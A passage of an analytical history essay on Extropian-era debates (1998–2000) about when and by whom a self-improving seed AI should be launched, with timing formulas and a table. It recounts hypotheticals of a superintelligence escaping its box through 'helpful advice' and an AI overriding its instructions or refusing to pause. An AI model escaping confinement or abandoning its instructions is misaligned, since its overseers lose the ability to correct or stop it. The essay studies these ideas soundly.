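# When to Launch a Self-Improving AI, and Who Should Decide

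## What launching the Singularity meant, and why its date was thought to be a choice

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence comes to drive events that humans can no longer follow or predict. Most writing on it is about whether it will happen, and in which decade. In the late 1990s, a small group of people began to argue about when it should happen. They believed that someone would one day trigger the Singularity by starting a particular program on a particular computer, and that whoever started the program could therefore choose the date.

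### The vocabulary

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

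The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge supplied the name "Singularity", which he had used in talks since 1982. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from networks of computers and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it, faster progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

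Most of the remaining terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began publishing on the subject at about twenty. A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design, so that each version can build a better one. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a seed AI that starts out dumber than a human and redesigns itself until it is smarter. The end product would be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

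How fast an AI's abilities rise matters more than anything else. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours, days or months. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years, with time to observe and correct. The boundary between the two has never been sharp. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a hard takeoff as taking hours or days in the glossary and weeks at most elsewhere, and he counted "months or years" as slow.

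That book-length document also set out the idea of Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for humans and stay so as it improves itself. Yudkowsky wanted the name to describe the AI's behaviour, whatever design produced it, and not to imply that the AI has anything like a human instinct for friendship.

Uploading was a proposed way to reach superhuman intelligence by copying a human mind into a computer and enhancing it there. Yudkowsky's glossary describes a procedure, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a microscopic robot enters the brain, studies one neuron until it can predict the neuron's outputs, and then takes over its job. The process repeats for every other neuron.

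Around 2000, the other catastrophe these people worried about most was nanowar, war fought with self-replicating molecular machines. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race, so his early plan called for a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

### Who was arguing, and where

The argument took place mainly on two email lists. The Extropians list brought together technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who wanted humans to outgrow their biological limits. Its participants included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Hanson complained that conversations there about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to take part in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

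On the other list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), Yudkowsky could address the readers as "people with a cause". He also had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which began as a nonprofit in July 2000 and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its stated goal was to deliberately create a seed AI capable of surpassing human intelligence. In June 2001 it had not yet started writing the code, so people on these lists were quarrelling over the launch of a machine that existed only in design documents.

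### Three acts under one word

"Launch" can mean running the program for the first time, letting it rewrite its own code, or giving it access to the world, whether by connecting it to the Internet or simply by acting on its advice. A cautious team might leave years between these steps.

Yudkowsky's example of the risk in merely running a program was Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had built out of rules of thumb that could modify other rules of thumb, including the ones doing the modifying. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that Lenat took a real, if tiny, risk when he first switched it on, because nothing like it had existed before and nobody yet knew that this kind of AI was a dead end. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists took seriously a chance, allegedly three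 in a million, that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and worked through the calculation. As far as he knew, nobody had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk. He thought somebody should have, because the danger was existential, meaning that it threatened human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the physicists had equations for a burning atmosphere, while Lenat had none for the point at which a program takes off, so it is hard to see what he could have calculated even if he had worried.

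Letting the program rewrite itself need not be the decisive act, according to Yudkowsky (2001). *Milestones for GISAI*, his SL4 post about his own design for a seed AI, laid out three stages of work. The program first modifies itself without much understanding, while its makers are still assembling general intelligence. Later it applies that intelligence to its own design and replaces its programmers' code with machine code of its own. Finally its skills, above all at design, rise to human level, or it acquires more hardware. He defined a hard takeoff as beginning only when the AI's self-improvement needs no significant human help and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence, so a program could rewrite itself for years without starting one.

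He could not say at which stage the takeoff would happen. His best guess was that it would come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it had a human amount. For safety's sake, he wanted builders to assume that it could come in either of the earlier stages. He thought he knew several things that would be sufficient to start a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so the absence of any one of them did not rule it out.

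The remaining candidate for the act of launching is giving the AI access to the world, which a layman would probably think of first. Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge thought this hopeless. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the prisoner would find a way out. (At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds by the jailers' clock.) In the symposium version of the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner escapes by offering the jailers "helpful advice", so any box that lets answers out also gives the machine a way to escape. Yudkowsky came to nearly the same conclusion and thought that withholding access would help only a little. An unfriendly superhuman AI was "probably"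 a total loss for humanity if it sat in a basement with a text terminal and no Internet connection, and "definitely" one if it was loose on the Internet.

### Why a hard takeoff makes them one act

If the takeoff is soft, the three acts remain separate. The makers run the program, watch it, fix what is wrong, let it rewrite itself a little more, and watch again. Someone can still shut it down at every step, and no single day counts as the launch. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who expected a slower takeoff, could therefore treat early systems as something to learn from.

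If the takeoff is hard, a team that has run the program and let it rewrite itself may never get to decide about access. The system goes from harmless to uncontrollable over a weekend, and the last human decision that counted is whichever one came before, though the team may not know which that was. Vinge imagined researchers protesting afterwards that they had only been tweaking some parameters. So the useful meaning of "launch" is the step after which a self-improving AI's makers can no longer count on being able to stop or correct it. Any of the three acts could be that step, and in a hard takeoff the remaining acts stop being separate decisions.

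Yudkowsky added that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how good it is at rewriting its own code, neither of which is connected to how good its goals are. A takeoff could therefore become possible before the AI is safe, and somebody would then have to delay the launch until it is.

All this assumes a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself very quickly, and nobody had direct evidence for that. Yudkowsky thought it the most likely outcome, and he also called it the "conservative" assumption in the engineer's sense. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. By this reasoning, even a team that found a hard takeoff unlikely would have reason to treat an early run as possibly final. But the argument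 is easy to act on only when extra safety is easy to add. Strengthening a bridge takes more money, whereas making an AI safer could delay its launch, and people who expected a nanowar did not think they had much time.

### Whether anyone gets to choose

Vinge thought humanity could not prevent the Singularity if it was possible, because every advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet a few paragraphs later he compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and said that humans have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He admitted that the right nudge might be hard to find.

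Yudkowsky built a movement on that freedom. He called *The Plan to Singularity* an "interventionist timeline", meaning that its dates were deadlines for action, not forecasts. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined "Singularitarian", which had meant a person who thinks the Singularity is coming, to mean a person who works to bring it about. He wrote that destiny is something that will happen regardless of what anyone does, whereas the Singularity was "something really cool that happens when we press a button."

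Ray Kurzweil, the most famous advocate of the Singularity, seemed not to think its date was a choice. An inventor of speech- and text-recognition systems and a popular author, he argued from long-run curves of computing power. When Goertzel suggested on SL4 that Kurzweil was probably trying to nudge the Singularity in a better direction, Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil was trying only to predict it and believed "in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism." Yudkowsky's theory was that Kurzweil wanted to convince people the Singularity would come, and calling for action would weaken that case. Saying that doing X would improve the chances of a good Singularity admits that without X it might go badly or not come at all.

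This is an opponent's account, and it relies on private conversations in which, Yudkowsky says, the idea of influencing the Singularity met with "blank incomprehension". Kurzweil's published remarks from the same months support some of it. *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002) records an online discussion from a few days earlier, in which the two took questions from an audience that included Yudkowsky. When a programmer asked how to join research leading to the Singularity, Kurzweil replied that there was no single such study, only thousands of smaller advances, and that it would take "a total disaster" to stop the process. Yudkowsky asked what the two guests would tell the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted that the threshold was so "clear cut", since self-improving AIs already existed within narrow limits, and then offered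 "Respect your elders". Vinge's answer did bear on timing, since he said that arms races against the clock seemed the most likely path to disaster.

Other remarks by Kurzweil fit Yudkowsky's portrait badly. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange from that February, discusses what More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, called "Passive Singularitarians", people who expect other people's work to save them and neglect even their own health in the meantime. Kurzweil said he shared More's antipathy to them. He added that technology could go badly wrong on the way, and said, "We do need to keep our eye on the ethical ball." He also thought that halting progress was "essentially impossible". Together, these remarks amount to the view that people can steer progress but cannot stop it. That is close to Vinge's view, so "blank incomprehension" is too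 strong. However, Kurzweil's picture does not seem to include a date that someone could set.

His mathematics shows why. In the exchange with More, Kurzweil lets computing power V be proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and lets that knowledge grow in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

The model's solution is exponential growth. Rising spending on computers makes growth even faster, and Kurzweil's fit to twentieth-century data predicts that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. The model has no term for a project, a team or a decision.

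Small changes to the equations produce very different forecasts. Moravec had objected that inventions multiply one another's effects, so V should grow as e^W, which makes computing power infinite at a finite date. The two men agreed that this was too optimistic and Kurzweil's version too pessimistic. But Kurzweil found that V = W² also produces an infinity, and he conceded that a "rather subtle difference" in assumptions determines whether growth is merely fast or becomes infinite. He simply assumed that real growth stays finite.

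The quarrel over activism is therefore largely about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky thought it bizarre that Kurzweil could predict superhuman AI for 2029 and yet no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040 (Kurzweil's own figure was the mid-2040s). Kurzweil answered in the chat that a machine able to pass for human in conversation changes little at first. Such machines must multiply, improve into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology, which takes a while. This is a coherent description of a soft takeoff lasting about fifteen years, with no single moment at which someone could choose to launch the Singularity. Yudkowsky pressed its weak point by asking why AIs thinking a million times faster than people would not shorten the wait. By his report, Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, to stay on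 course. This is a weak answer, because Kurzweil had drawn his curves from a century in which humans did the designing. The data don't show that the curves would hold once machines took over the work, or that the machines would finish it in a weekend.

More's view fell between theirs. He thought the Singularity was likely, gradual and not at all inevitable, and that it would need "vast amounts of hard work" and some luck. He thought human choices matter a great deal, but that millions of people make them over decades and no single choice launches the Singularity.

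If a hard takeoff is even possible, somebody faces a decision that cannot be reversed. Anyone planning for that decision has to say when to launch, what readiness test the AI or its makers must pass first, and who decides. The timing has to account for what each year of delay would lose through deaths, other catastrophes or a worse project launching first.

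## Yudkowsky and den Otter on launching early or waiting for uploading (1999–2000)

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival, and probably less. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but he expected a nanowar before 2015. In the best case his own AI project, then called Elisson, would succeed in 2006, but the first nanowar could come as early as 2003. He wrote that with dates like these he could not be picky about what kind of Singularity to accept.

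Den Otter, a fellow list member who argued openly from self-interest, quoted these figures in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until he could become superintelligent himself. Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about this on and off for a year.

### Why nanotechnology set the deadline

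Yudkowsky called a superintelligence's treatment of humans a fifty-fifty coin flip, in a passage that Brown (1999) quoted back to the list in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He also thought that chance offered about ten times as much hope as all the other happy outcomes combined. Together with the 30%, that gives AI at best slightly better than even odds of arriving before the catastrophe. By August his estimate of the coin flip varied with his mood. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, put the chance of a benevolent AI at 10% on some days and 70% on others, and maintained that AI was humanity's best chance even on the 10% days.

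Den Otter had pointed out that the world had gone more than fifty years without a nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons have features that make restraint possible. Only two countries had enough of them to wreck the planet. Building an arsenal takes years, so rivals can detect it, and the two big arsenals grew gradually, so each side could always retaliate in kind. Bombs also do not copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could go from a first working unit to a full arsenal in hours. Whoever struck first might win, and far too many people would be able to strike.

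This comparison of two kinds of weapon is reasonable, but the argument for haste depends on when the second kind will arrive, and the comparison gives no date. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky admitted that he found it difficult to picture the descent into war and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. He dated technologies in "CRNS" time (current rate, no Singularity), the year each would arrive if progress kept its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. In August 1999 he had nanotechnology at 2015, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. In the *Plan* he changed the even-odds date for nanotechnology to 2010 or earlier, citing reported breakthroughs and large investments. To come before nanotechnology, AI would have to arrive about ten years ahead of schedule, which he considered feasible because AI is easy to invest in, and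 uploading would have to arrive thirty years ahead, which he called basically impossible.

He chose between these races by expected value. For each action, one lists the futures it might lead to, multiplies the probability of each by its value, and adds up the results:

V(action) = Σ P(future | action) × V(future)

In Yudkowsky's example, one action carries a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while another carries a 20% chance of nanowar and a 45% chance of a Singularity. He did not say which is better, and the answer depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If every other future counts as zero, the second action is better when a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. He concluded that an action matters only in how it changes the probabilities. Someone who sabotaged AI projects for the sake of uploading would make both kinds of Singularity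 less likely and a nanowar more likely.

He also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. In that case, he wanted survival stations in space, away from the danger, so that some part of humanity would survive to build an AI later. He thought it would be even more effective to design a crude seed AI in advance and run it on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

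### What den Otter was waiting for

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was wrong to rank nanoweapons as a greater danger than superintelligence. He saw nanoweapons as fairly stupid devices used by fairly stupid people. He thought a few people could survive a war fought with them by waiting on Mars, but nobody could hide from a hostile "Power", the list's word for a superintelligence. He regarded any Power other than himself as an unacceptable threat, whether it began as a program or as a person, because no human could predict what it would do. He preferred no Singularity to one that left him at the mercy of such a Power.

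Den Otter trusted nobody, so he could not wait for a good person to upload first. In a second *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999), he proposed a small group, bound by contract, whose members would pool their money and upload at the same moment. Another list member, Michael Lorrey, suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and something like an oath of office. Den Otter answered that the most dangerous people would pass, and that even a sincere altruist could turn genocidal after an upgrade. He was probably right, but the same objection applies to his own group, whose members would have no more reason to trust one another once the upgrades began.

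Yudkowsky (1999), in his own *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, argued that den Otter's plan failed on selfish grounds. If only one human can ever become a Power, everyone has a reason to sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of winning would be at most one in a hundred. Delay would also make "a killing war" much more likely. Yudkowsky concluded that even an egoist should want somebody to build an AI as fast as possible, because a friendly AI might upgrade him along with everyone else.

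In August den Otter pointed out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's timetable. Yudkowsky expected nearly everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, asked why uploading should then take another 25 years. He thought it could arrive by about 2020, together with AI, in which case nothing would be lost by waiting for it. He had also looked up the article by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle that Yudkowsky cited for the 2040 date, and the date was not in it.

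In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded that Merkle had described a way to map the brain's wiring, which is not uploading, and that the date of 2040 assumed a world without nanotechnology. He offered a new timetable, counted from the first assembler: military "goo" after three months, spaceships after six, shields against accidental goo after a year, a lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. This shortened the gap between the weapons and uploading from 25 years to less than four, though den Otter would still have to live through it. Yudkowsky thought den Otter would not get the chance, because the US government would confiscate the technology long before anyone built a colony.

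In the same post he admitted that soldiers might misuse AI too, and that any technology that could save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped for a "sharp snap" from less than human to more than human intelligence, so that no AI would be both dangerous and controllable for long. His case for haste therefore depended on a hard takeoff, because in a soft one, rushing AI would also bring forward the years when people could use it as a weapon.

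### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened the argument that March with an offer meant to satisfy an egoist. He proposed a "Sysop", a single superintelligent AI instructed to give everyone, den Otter included, the chance to upload and upgrade, and to stop them from harming one another. The upgraded minds would reach the physical world only through the Sysop, much as programs reach a computer's hardware only through its operating system. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI with these instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015, but that uploading a thousand people at once was not.

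In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, den Otter (2000) asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He argued that because humans would create the initial design, it could contain a flaw that eventually made the Sysop murderous, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. He compared the scheme to a government that put a chip in every citizen to correct bad behaviour. He said Yudkowsky could continue his research but should hold back "the final steps" until it was certain that neither uploading nor escape into space would work in time. Den Otter would then support a Sysop, provided it was temporary. He imagined switching on an AI if grey goo were eating the planet, or if the last survivors were on a space station with failing life support.

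Den Otter's condition for launch thus depends on the state of the world. The AI itself does not have to pass any test, because people with nothing left to lose have no reason to be selective. In effect, he wanted a finished AI kept in reserve as insurance.

Yudkowsky (2000), in a reply with the same title, listed the risks of waiting. A surprise attack could destroy the laboratory, untested software might fail when missiles were already on their way, or a government might ban self-improving AI before anyone had finished the Sysop. Meanwhile, 150,000 people were dying every day. His advice was to "deploy any developed Sysop immediately". This is a good answer to den Otter, whose plan depended on a warning that might never come. But untested software is just as much a problem for a team that launches on the day it finishes.

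Yudkowsky's own readiness test was, in effect, whether the builders were confident in their work. He had considered a "programmer override" but rejected it because he thought the public anxiety it caused would do more harm than not having one. The builders would have to get the AI right the first time, by which he meant giving it a design that tolerates flaws. He also believed that any betrayal would come early, so people who survived the Sysop's first few hours would be safe forever. Den Otter replied on 15 March that a few hours might be thousands or even millions of years to such a mind, long enough for it to change beyond recognition.

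The two also discussed a delay after launch, which Yudkowsky called the Pause. He believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover an objective morality that would override its instructions. This alarmed den Otter, who did not want to die for a moral truth. So Yudkowsky had considered a seed AI that would stop improving itself just short of that discovery, upload humanity, let everyone enjoy a couple of thousand millennia of subjective time, and then continue. This would waste only a few hours of outside time.

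Yudkowsky rejected the idea because he did not expect the AI to stick to it. An AI that was unsure whether an objective morality exists could always upgrade itself a little further to find out, and he thought the AI would be right to do so. His design rule was that an instruction is stable only if the AI would think of it again after someone deleted it. Den Otter thought the Pause sounded good, but he doubted that what is good from an AI's point of view must be good from a human one. If Yudkowsky was right that nobody can rely on an AI to pause, its makers must do any waiting before they launch it.

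Neither Yudkowsky nor den Otter proposed asking anyone outside their own circle to help decide. Yudkowsky said he wanted a consensus of "all major Extropians and organizations". He did not mean a vote, because he thought the right choice was a matter of fact that all rational people would see. Den Otter's group would decide for itself. When Yudkowsky suggested that people might oppose the group's plan to upload and then erase the rest of humanity if they were told about it, den Otter replied that the erasing was "optional".

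### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

On 14 March Yudkowsky reduced the dispute to a choice between two boxes. Box A, the Sysop, gave at least a 30% chance of survival. Box B, uploading without a Sysop, gave any given person at most a 0.1% chance. He wrote that one needed only to know which number was larger, not to look inside the boxes.

Den Otter asked where the 30% and 0.1% came from. Yudkowsky answered the next day that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". He got the 0.1% by assuming that in any group of uploaded people, either attack would beat defence or the first to upgrade would leave the others behind, so only one could end up on top. By symmetry, each member of a group of a thousand would then have a one in a thousand chance. Den Otter replied on 18 March that a number pulled out of thin air could be anything, including less than 0.1%, and that a little control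 was still better than none. He added that if Yudkowsky insisted on a Sysop, he should build between three and ten of them and let them act only by majority vote, like the duplicate computers on a passenger jet.

Yudkowsky gave up the figure and, in a post the same day, put the Sysop's chances between 10% and 70%. He thought nobody could justify more than 70%, because so much was unknowable and because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the sky shows no trace of older civilisations, which should have built superintelligences long ago. Going below 10% would require being more than 90% sure that superintelligences adopt hostile goals of their own or that nobody can give them stable goals, and he thought nobody knew that much. In a correction an hour and a half later, he added that den Otter would surely accept 70% as an upper bound.

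Den Otter accepted the 10–70% range as "reasonable enough", though he called the odds pretty bad. He gave in too easily, because not knowing whether a plan will fail does not guarantee it a 10% chance of success. If it did, every plan that nobody understands would have that chance. Den Otter claimed the same range for uploading, because he thought superintelligent people would deter one another from attacking, as the nuclear powers had. Yudkowsky answered on 26 March that such a truce, once in place, might have a 20–40% chance of holding. But he could not see how a thousand people could reach it, since the first to be upgraded would have every reason to take control before the others caught up. The contrast between 30% and 0.1% therefore rested on a guess about whether people could upgrade at the same pace.

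By then den Otter had made the larger concession that Yudkowsky's approach made sense as the "last desperate effort of a dying race" if nanotechnology was fairly easy and quickly became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier than upgrading people. If matters were less urgent, he thought gradual uploading was better. Yudkowsky replied that they were in the first situation. They now agreed on what would justify haste but disagreed about how dangerous the next few years would be.

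### When waiting pays

Neither man wrote down a formula, but their dispute contains one. Suppose a team could launch an AI today with a chance s of a good outcome. If it waits T years, the world must first get through those years without some other catastrophe. When the chance of catastrophe is h each year, the world gets through with probability (1 − h)^T. The team then launches with a chance of success s′, which should be higher than s if it has used the time well. Waiting pays only if

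(1 − h)^T × s′ > s

Take Yudkowsky's 30% for s, ten years for T and 5% for h. His forecasts imply a yearly risk close to that, since even odds of a nanowar between 1999 and 2015 work out at about 4% a year. The world survives ten years at 5% with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The later launch must therefore have a chance of success above 0.30/0.60, or about 50%. Other values of h give very different answers:

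| Yearly risk of catastrophe (h) | s′ needed to justify waiting 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.3% | 30.6% | 31% |
| 1% | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| 2% | 37% | 45% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 84% | impossible |
| 10% | 86% | impossible | impossible |

At a risk of 0.1% a year, a team that can raise its chance of success by a third of a percentage point in ten years should wait. Above about 11.3% a year, it should not wait ten years even if success would then be certain. Whether den Otter's plan is worth the wait also depends on the yearly risk. If uploading took until 2040, he would have to wait forty years, and at 5% a year even certain success would not justify that. At 1% a year, uploading would need a 45% chance of success, which is well within the range he claimed for it.

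The range on which the two agreed, 10–70%, does not settle the timing either. If waiting takes ten years and the yearly risk is 5%, a team with a 10% chance of success needs to raise it to only 17% to justify the wait, while a team with a 70% chance should launch at once. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had warned against trusting his method where small changes in the assumptions change the result. That warning is important for the choice between an AI now and a better AI later, though it hardly mattered when he compared 30% with 0.1%.

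That choice barely came up, because both men treated an AI's motives as a coin flip and agreed that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind. If no amount of work can improve the odds, s′ equals s, and any yearly risk, even one in a million, is a reason to launch today. This premise strengthened the case for haste more than the prospect of nanowar did. But Yudkowsky did not hold it consistently. On 26 March he wrote that a badly designed, fragile goal system was a danger within his control, and that he expected to understand how to avoid it once he could build the early stages of the AI. If work can improve the odds, waiting another year is worthwhile when it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/(1 − h). With a 30% chance of success and a yearly risk of 5%, the extra year would have to raise that chance by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

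Assuming a constant h makes the case for haste look stronger than it is in one respect. Nanoweapons cannot kill anyone before they exist, so on Yudkowsky's timetable the risk would stay low for years and then jump within three months of the first assembler. Waiting would add little risk until shortly before the jump, and den Otter's idea of keeping an AI in reserve would be a sensible precaution if anyone could predict when the jump would come.

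In another respect the formula understates the cost of waiting, because it ignores ordinary deaths. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people died each year, or 0.9% of the six billion then alive. Someone who cares only about his own survival, as den Otter did, should add his own yearly risk of dying to h. Technotranscendence (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky: Both!*, a list member posting under that name, raised this in the middle of the exchange, with the example of dying in a car accident that same day. (The formula also leaves out the value of future lives, which Bostrom put at the centre of his own calculation in 2003.)

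### How the forecasts fared

There was no nanowar by 2015 and no seed AI by 2020. Survival alone does not prove that Yudkowsky overestimated the risk. At 5% a year, the world would still have had a 25% chance of surviving from 1999 to 2026, and if it had not survived, nobody would be here to discuss it. The better evidence is that nobody had built a self-replicating assembler by 2015, so the risk from nanowar in those years was close to zero.

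A team that finished a seed AI in 2005, the *Plan*'s preferred date, and followed the advice to deploy it immediately would have accepted a 30–90% chance of disaster, by Yudkowsky's own estimate, to avoid a war that did not happen. That choice looks worse in hindsight than it was, because a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, but the argument's weaknesses were visible at the time: Yudkowsky could not describe how the war would start, and he had misremembered his source for the uploading date. In March 1999 Brown had already told the list that humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies even without an early seed AI.

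Yudkowsky's date for AI looks better than his date for nanowar. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks progress toward AI that can do AI research, which is close to what he meant by a seed AI. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

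If an automated coder counts as a seed AI and arrives in mid 2028, Yudkowsky's forecast of 21 years was about eight years too short. He also wrongly expected nanotechnology to come first and wanted a crash programme to put AI ahead of it, but AI is now on course to arrive first without one. People still discuss den Otter's preferred option, improving people, though its deadline has also passed. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) covers a January panel at which Yudkowsky, More and other veterans of the list discussed enhancing human brains as a possibly safer path if nobody can make powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky, who by then had long wanted to know the outcome before any launch, was sceptical.

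The argument for haste can survive the loss of its nanowar, because anyone can put another danger in its place. The obvious candidate now is that a worse project will launch first. But this danger fits the formula differently, because a nanowar would have ended everything, whereas a rival's AI might turn out well. Let r be the yearly chance that a rival launches, and q the chance that its AI is good for humanity. Waiting then pays if

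(1 − r)^T × s′ + [1 − (1 − r)^T] × q > s

With r at 5%, a ten-year wait and s at 30%, the threshold stays at about 50% if the rival is certain to fail, and falls to 43% if the rival has a 10% chance of success. If the rival is as likely to succeed as the team, any improvement justifies waiting, however close the race. The decision therefore depends on how much worse the rival's chances are, and each team has an obvious motive to exaggerate the difference. Den Otter would have rejected the calculation because it counts a good outcome as a success no matter who becomes the first Power.

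## Leitl's threat to bomb an AI laboratory, and who may decide (2000)

Den Otter and Yudkowsky had argued about when to launch as though whoever held the finished AI would decide. Six months later, another member of the Extropians list, Eugene Leitl, wanted outsiders to be able to stop a launch they feared, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Leitl wrote from a Munich university address.

### The threat

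Leitl's fear came from evolutionary algorithms, which make random variations of a program and keep the ones that work best. On 27 September, Leitl (2000) predicted in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that the first AI to arise in a network would spread mutated copies of itself like a computer worm. Copying is much faster than adding computers, so the copies would immediately run short of resources and have to compete for them. He thought people could offer these AIs nothing that the AIs could not get for themselves.

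Two days later, under the same heading, Leitl proposed regulating any code that uses evolution to rewrite machine instructions. Laboratories would run it only on permanently offline computers, in secure buildings that data could enter but never leave, and would destroy old hard disks on site with thermite. Volunteer projects spread over home computers would be illegal. He admitted that these rules would contain infectious code but not an AI, but argued that fewer laboratories meant fewer places where a takeoff could begin, which would buy time. He wrote that if he knew somebody was about to build a superhuman AI before humanity was ready, "despite an universal moratorium", he would nuke that person without a second thought.

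The threat began as a way to enforce a ban, but the version Yudkowsky quoted a few hours later did not mention one. In it, Leitl said he would "literally nuke individual facilities" given a convincing threat, and that this should be standard procedure. He did not say who would hold the weapon or who had to be convinced.

### "Trust the engineer"

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, answered first that the builders would know more than the bomber. If an AI's creators said that they had worked hard to make it friendly and that the chances were as good as they would ever get, he asked, on what grounds would someone who could not have written the code overrule them?

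He then argued against putting the launch to a vote. He wrote that democracy is the only known way for humans to live together, because the same people deal with one another again and again. But a launch would happen only once, when one group created one mind, and that mind would create the Singularity. He thought this followed from the nature of technology and intelligence, so no policy could change it. The launch was therefore a single decision about an engineering problem, and the best solution was "to trust the engineer who makes it". He argued that more politics would mean more coercion and a smaller chance of a good outcome.

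Yudkowsky did not explain why repetition matters so much. Presumably it matters because voters can repeal a bad law at the next election, but nobody can undo a bad launch. But an irreversible decision usually calls for more checks beforehand, just as courts allow more appeals against a death sentence than against a parking fine.

Yudkowsky also trusted people outside his own project. He named Drexler and several list members, and he was willing to trust the intentions of any AI programmer who had not shown himself untrustworthy, and the competence of any successful team with a basic concern for Friendly AI. Within an hour he posted a correction, saying that good intentions were not enough without competence and that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever would build the first AI. He left the decision to the engineer mostly because he trusted everyone else even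 less, and he saw no alternative because he thought any system of coercion would make matters worse. All he could do was publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

That afternoon Robin Hanson called this the "Spock theory of who to trust". A week earlier Yudkowsky had refused to rely on the EarthWeb, an imagined decision-making network of people, betting markets and software, because crowds get emotional and make stupid mistakes. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, replied that if people recognised that scientists knew best, nobody would bet against them, and scientists would run the EarthWeb anyway. Yudkowsky's scheme differs from the market only when the public does not agree that scientists know best, and then it imposes a choice that people would not make for themselves.

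The next day Samantha Atkins, who also opposed the bombing, disputed the premise that there would be one engineer. She argued that many teams would try to build a self-improving AI, and asked why a team with "white hats" should finish before one with black or grey hats. She also did not believe that only one AI would matter. Yudkowsky's only answer to the problem of rival teams had been a promise to try to be first, which every other team could also make.

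### A licence for everyone

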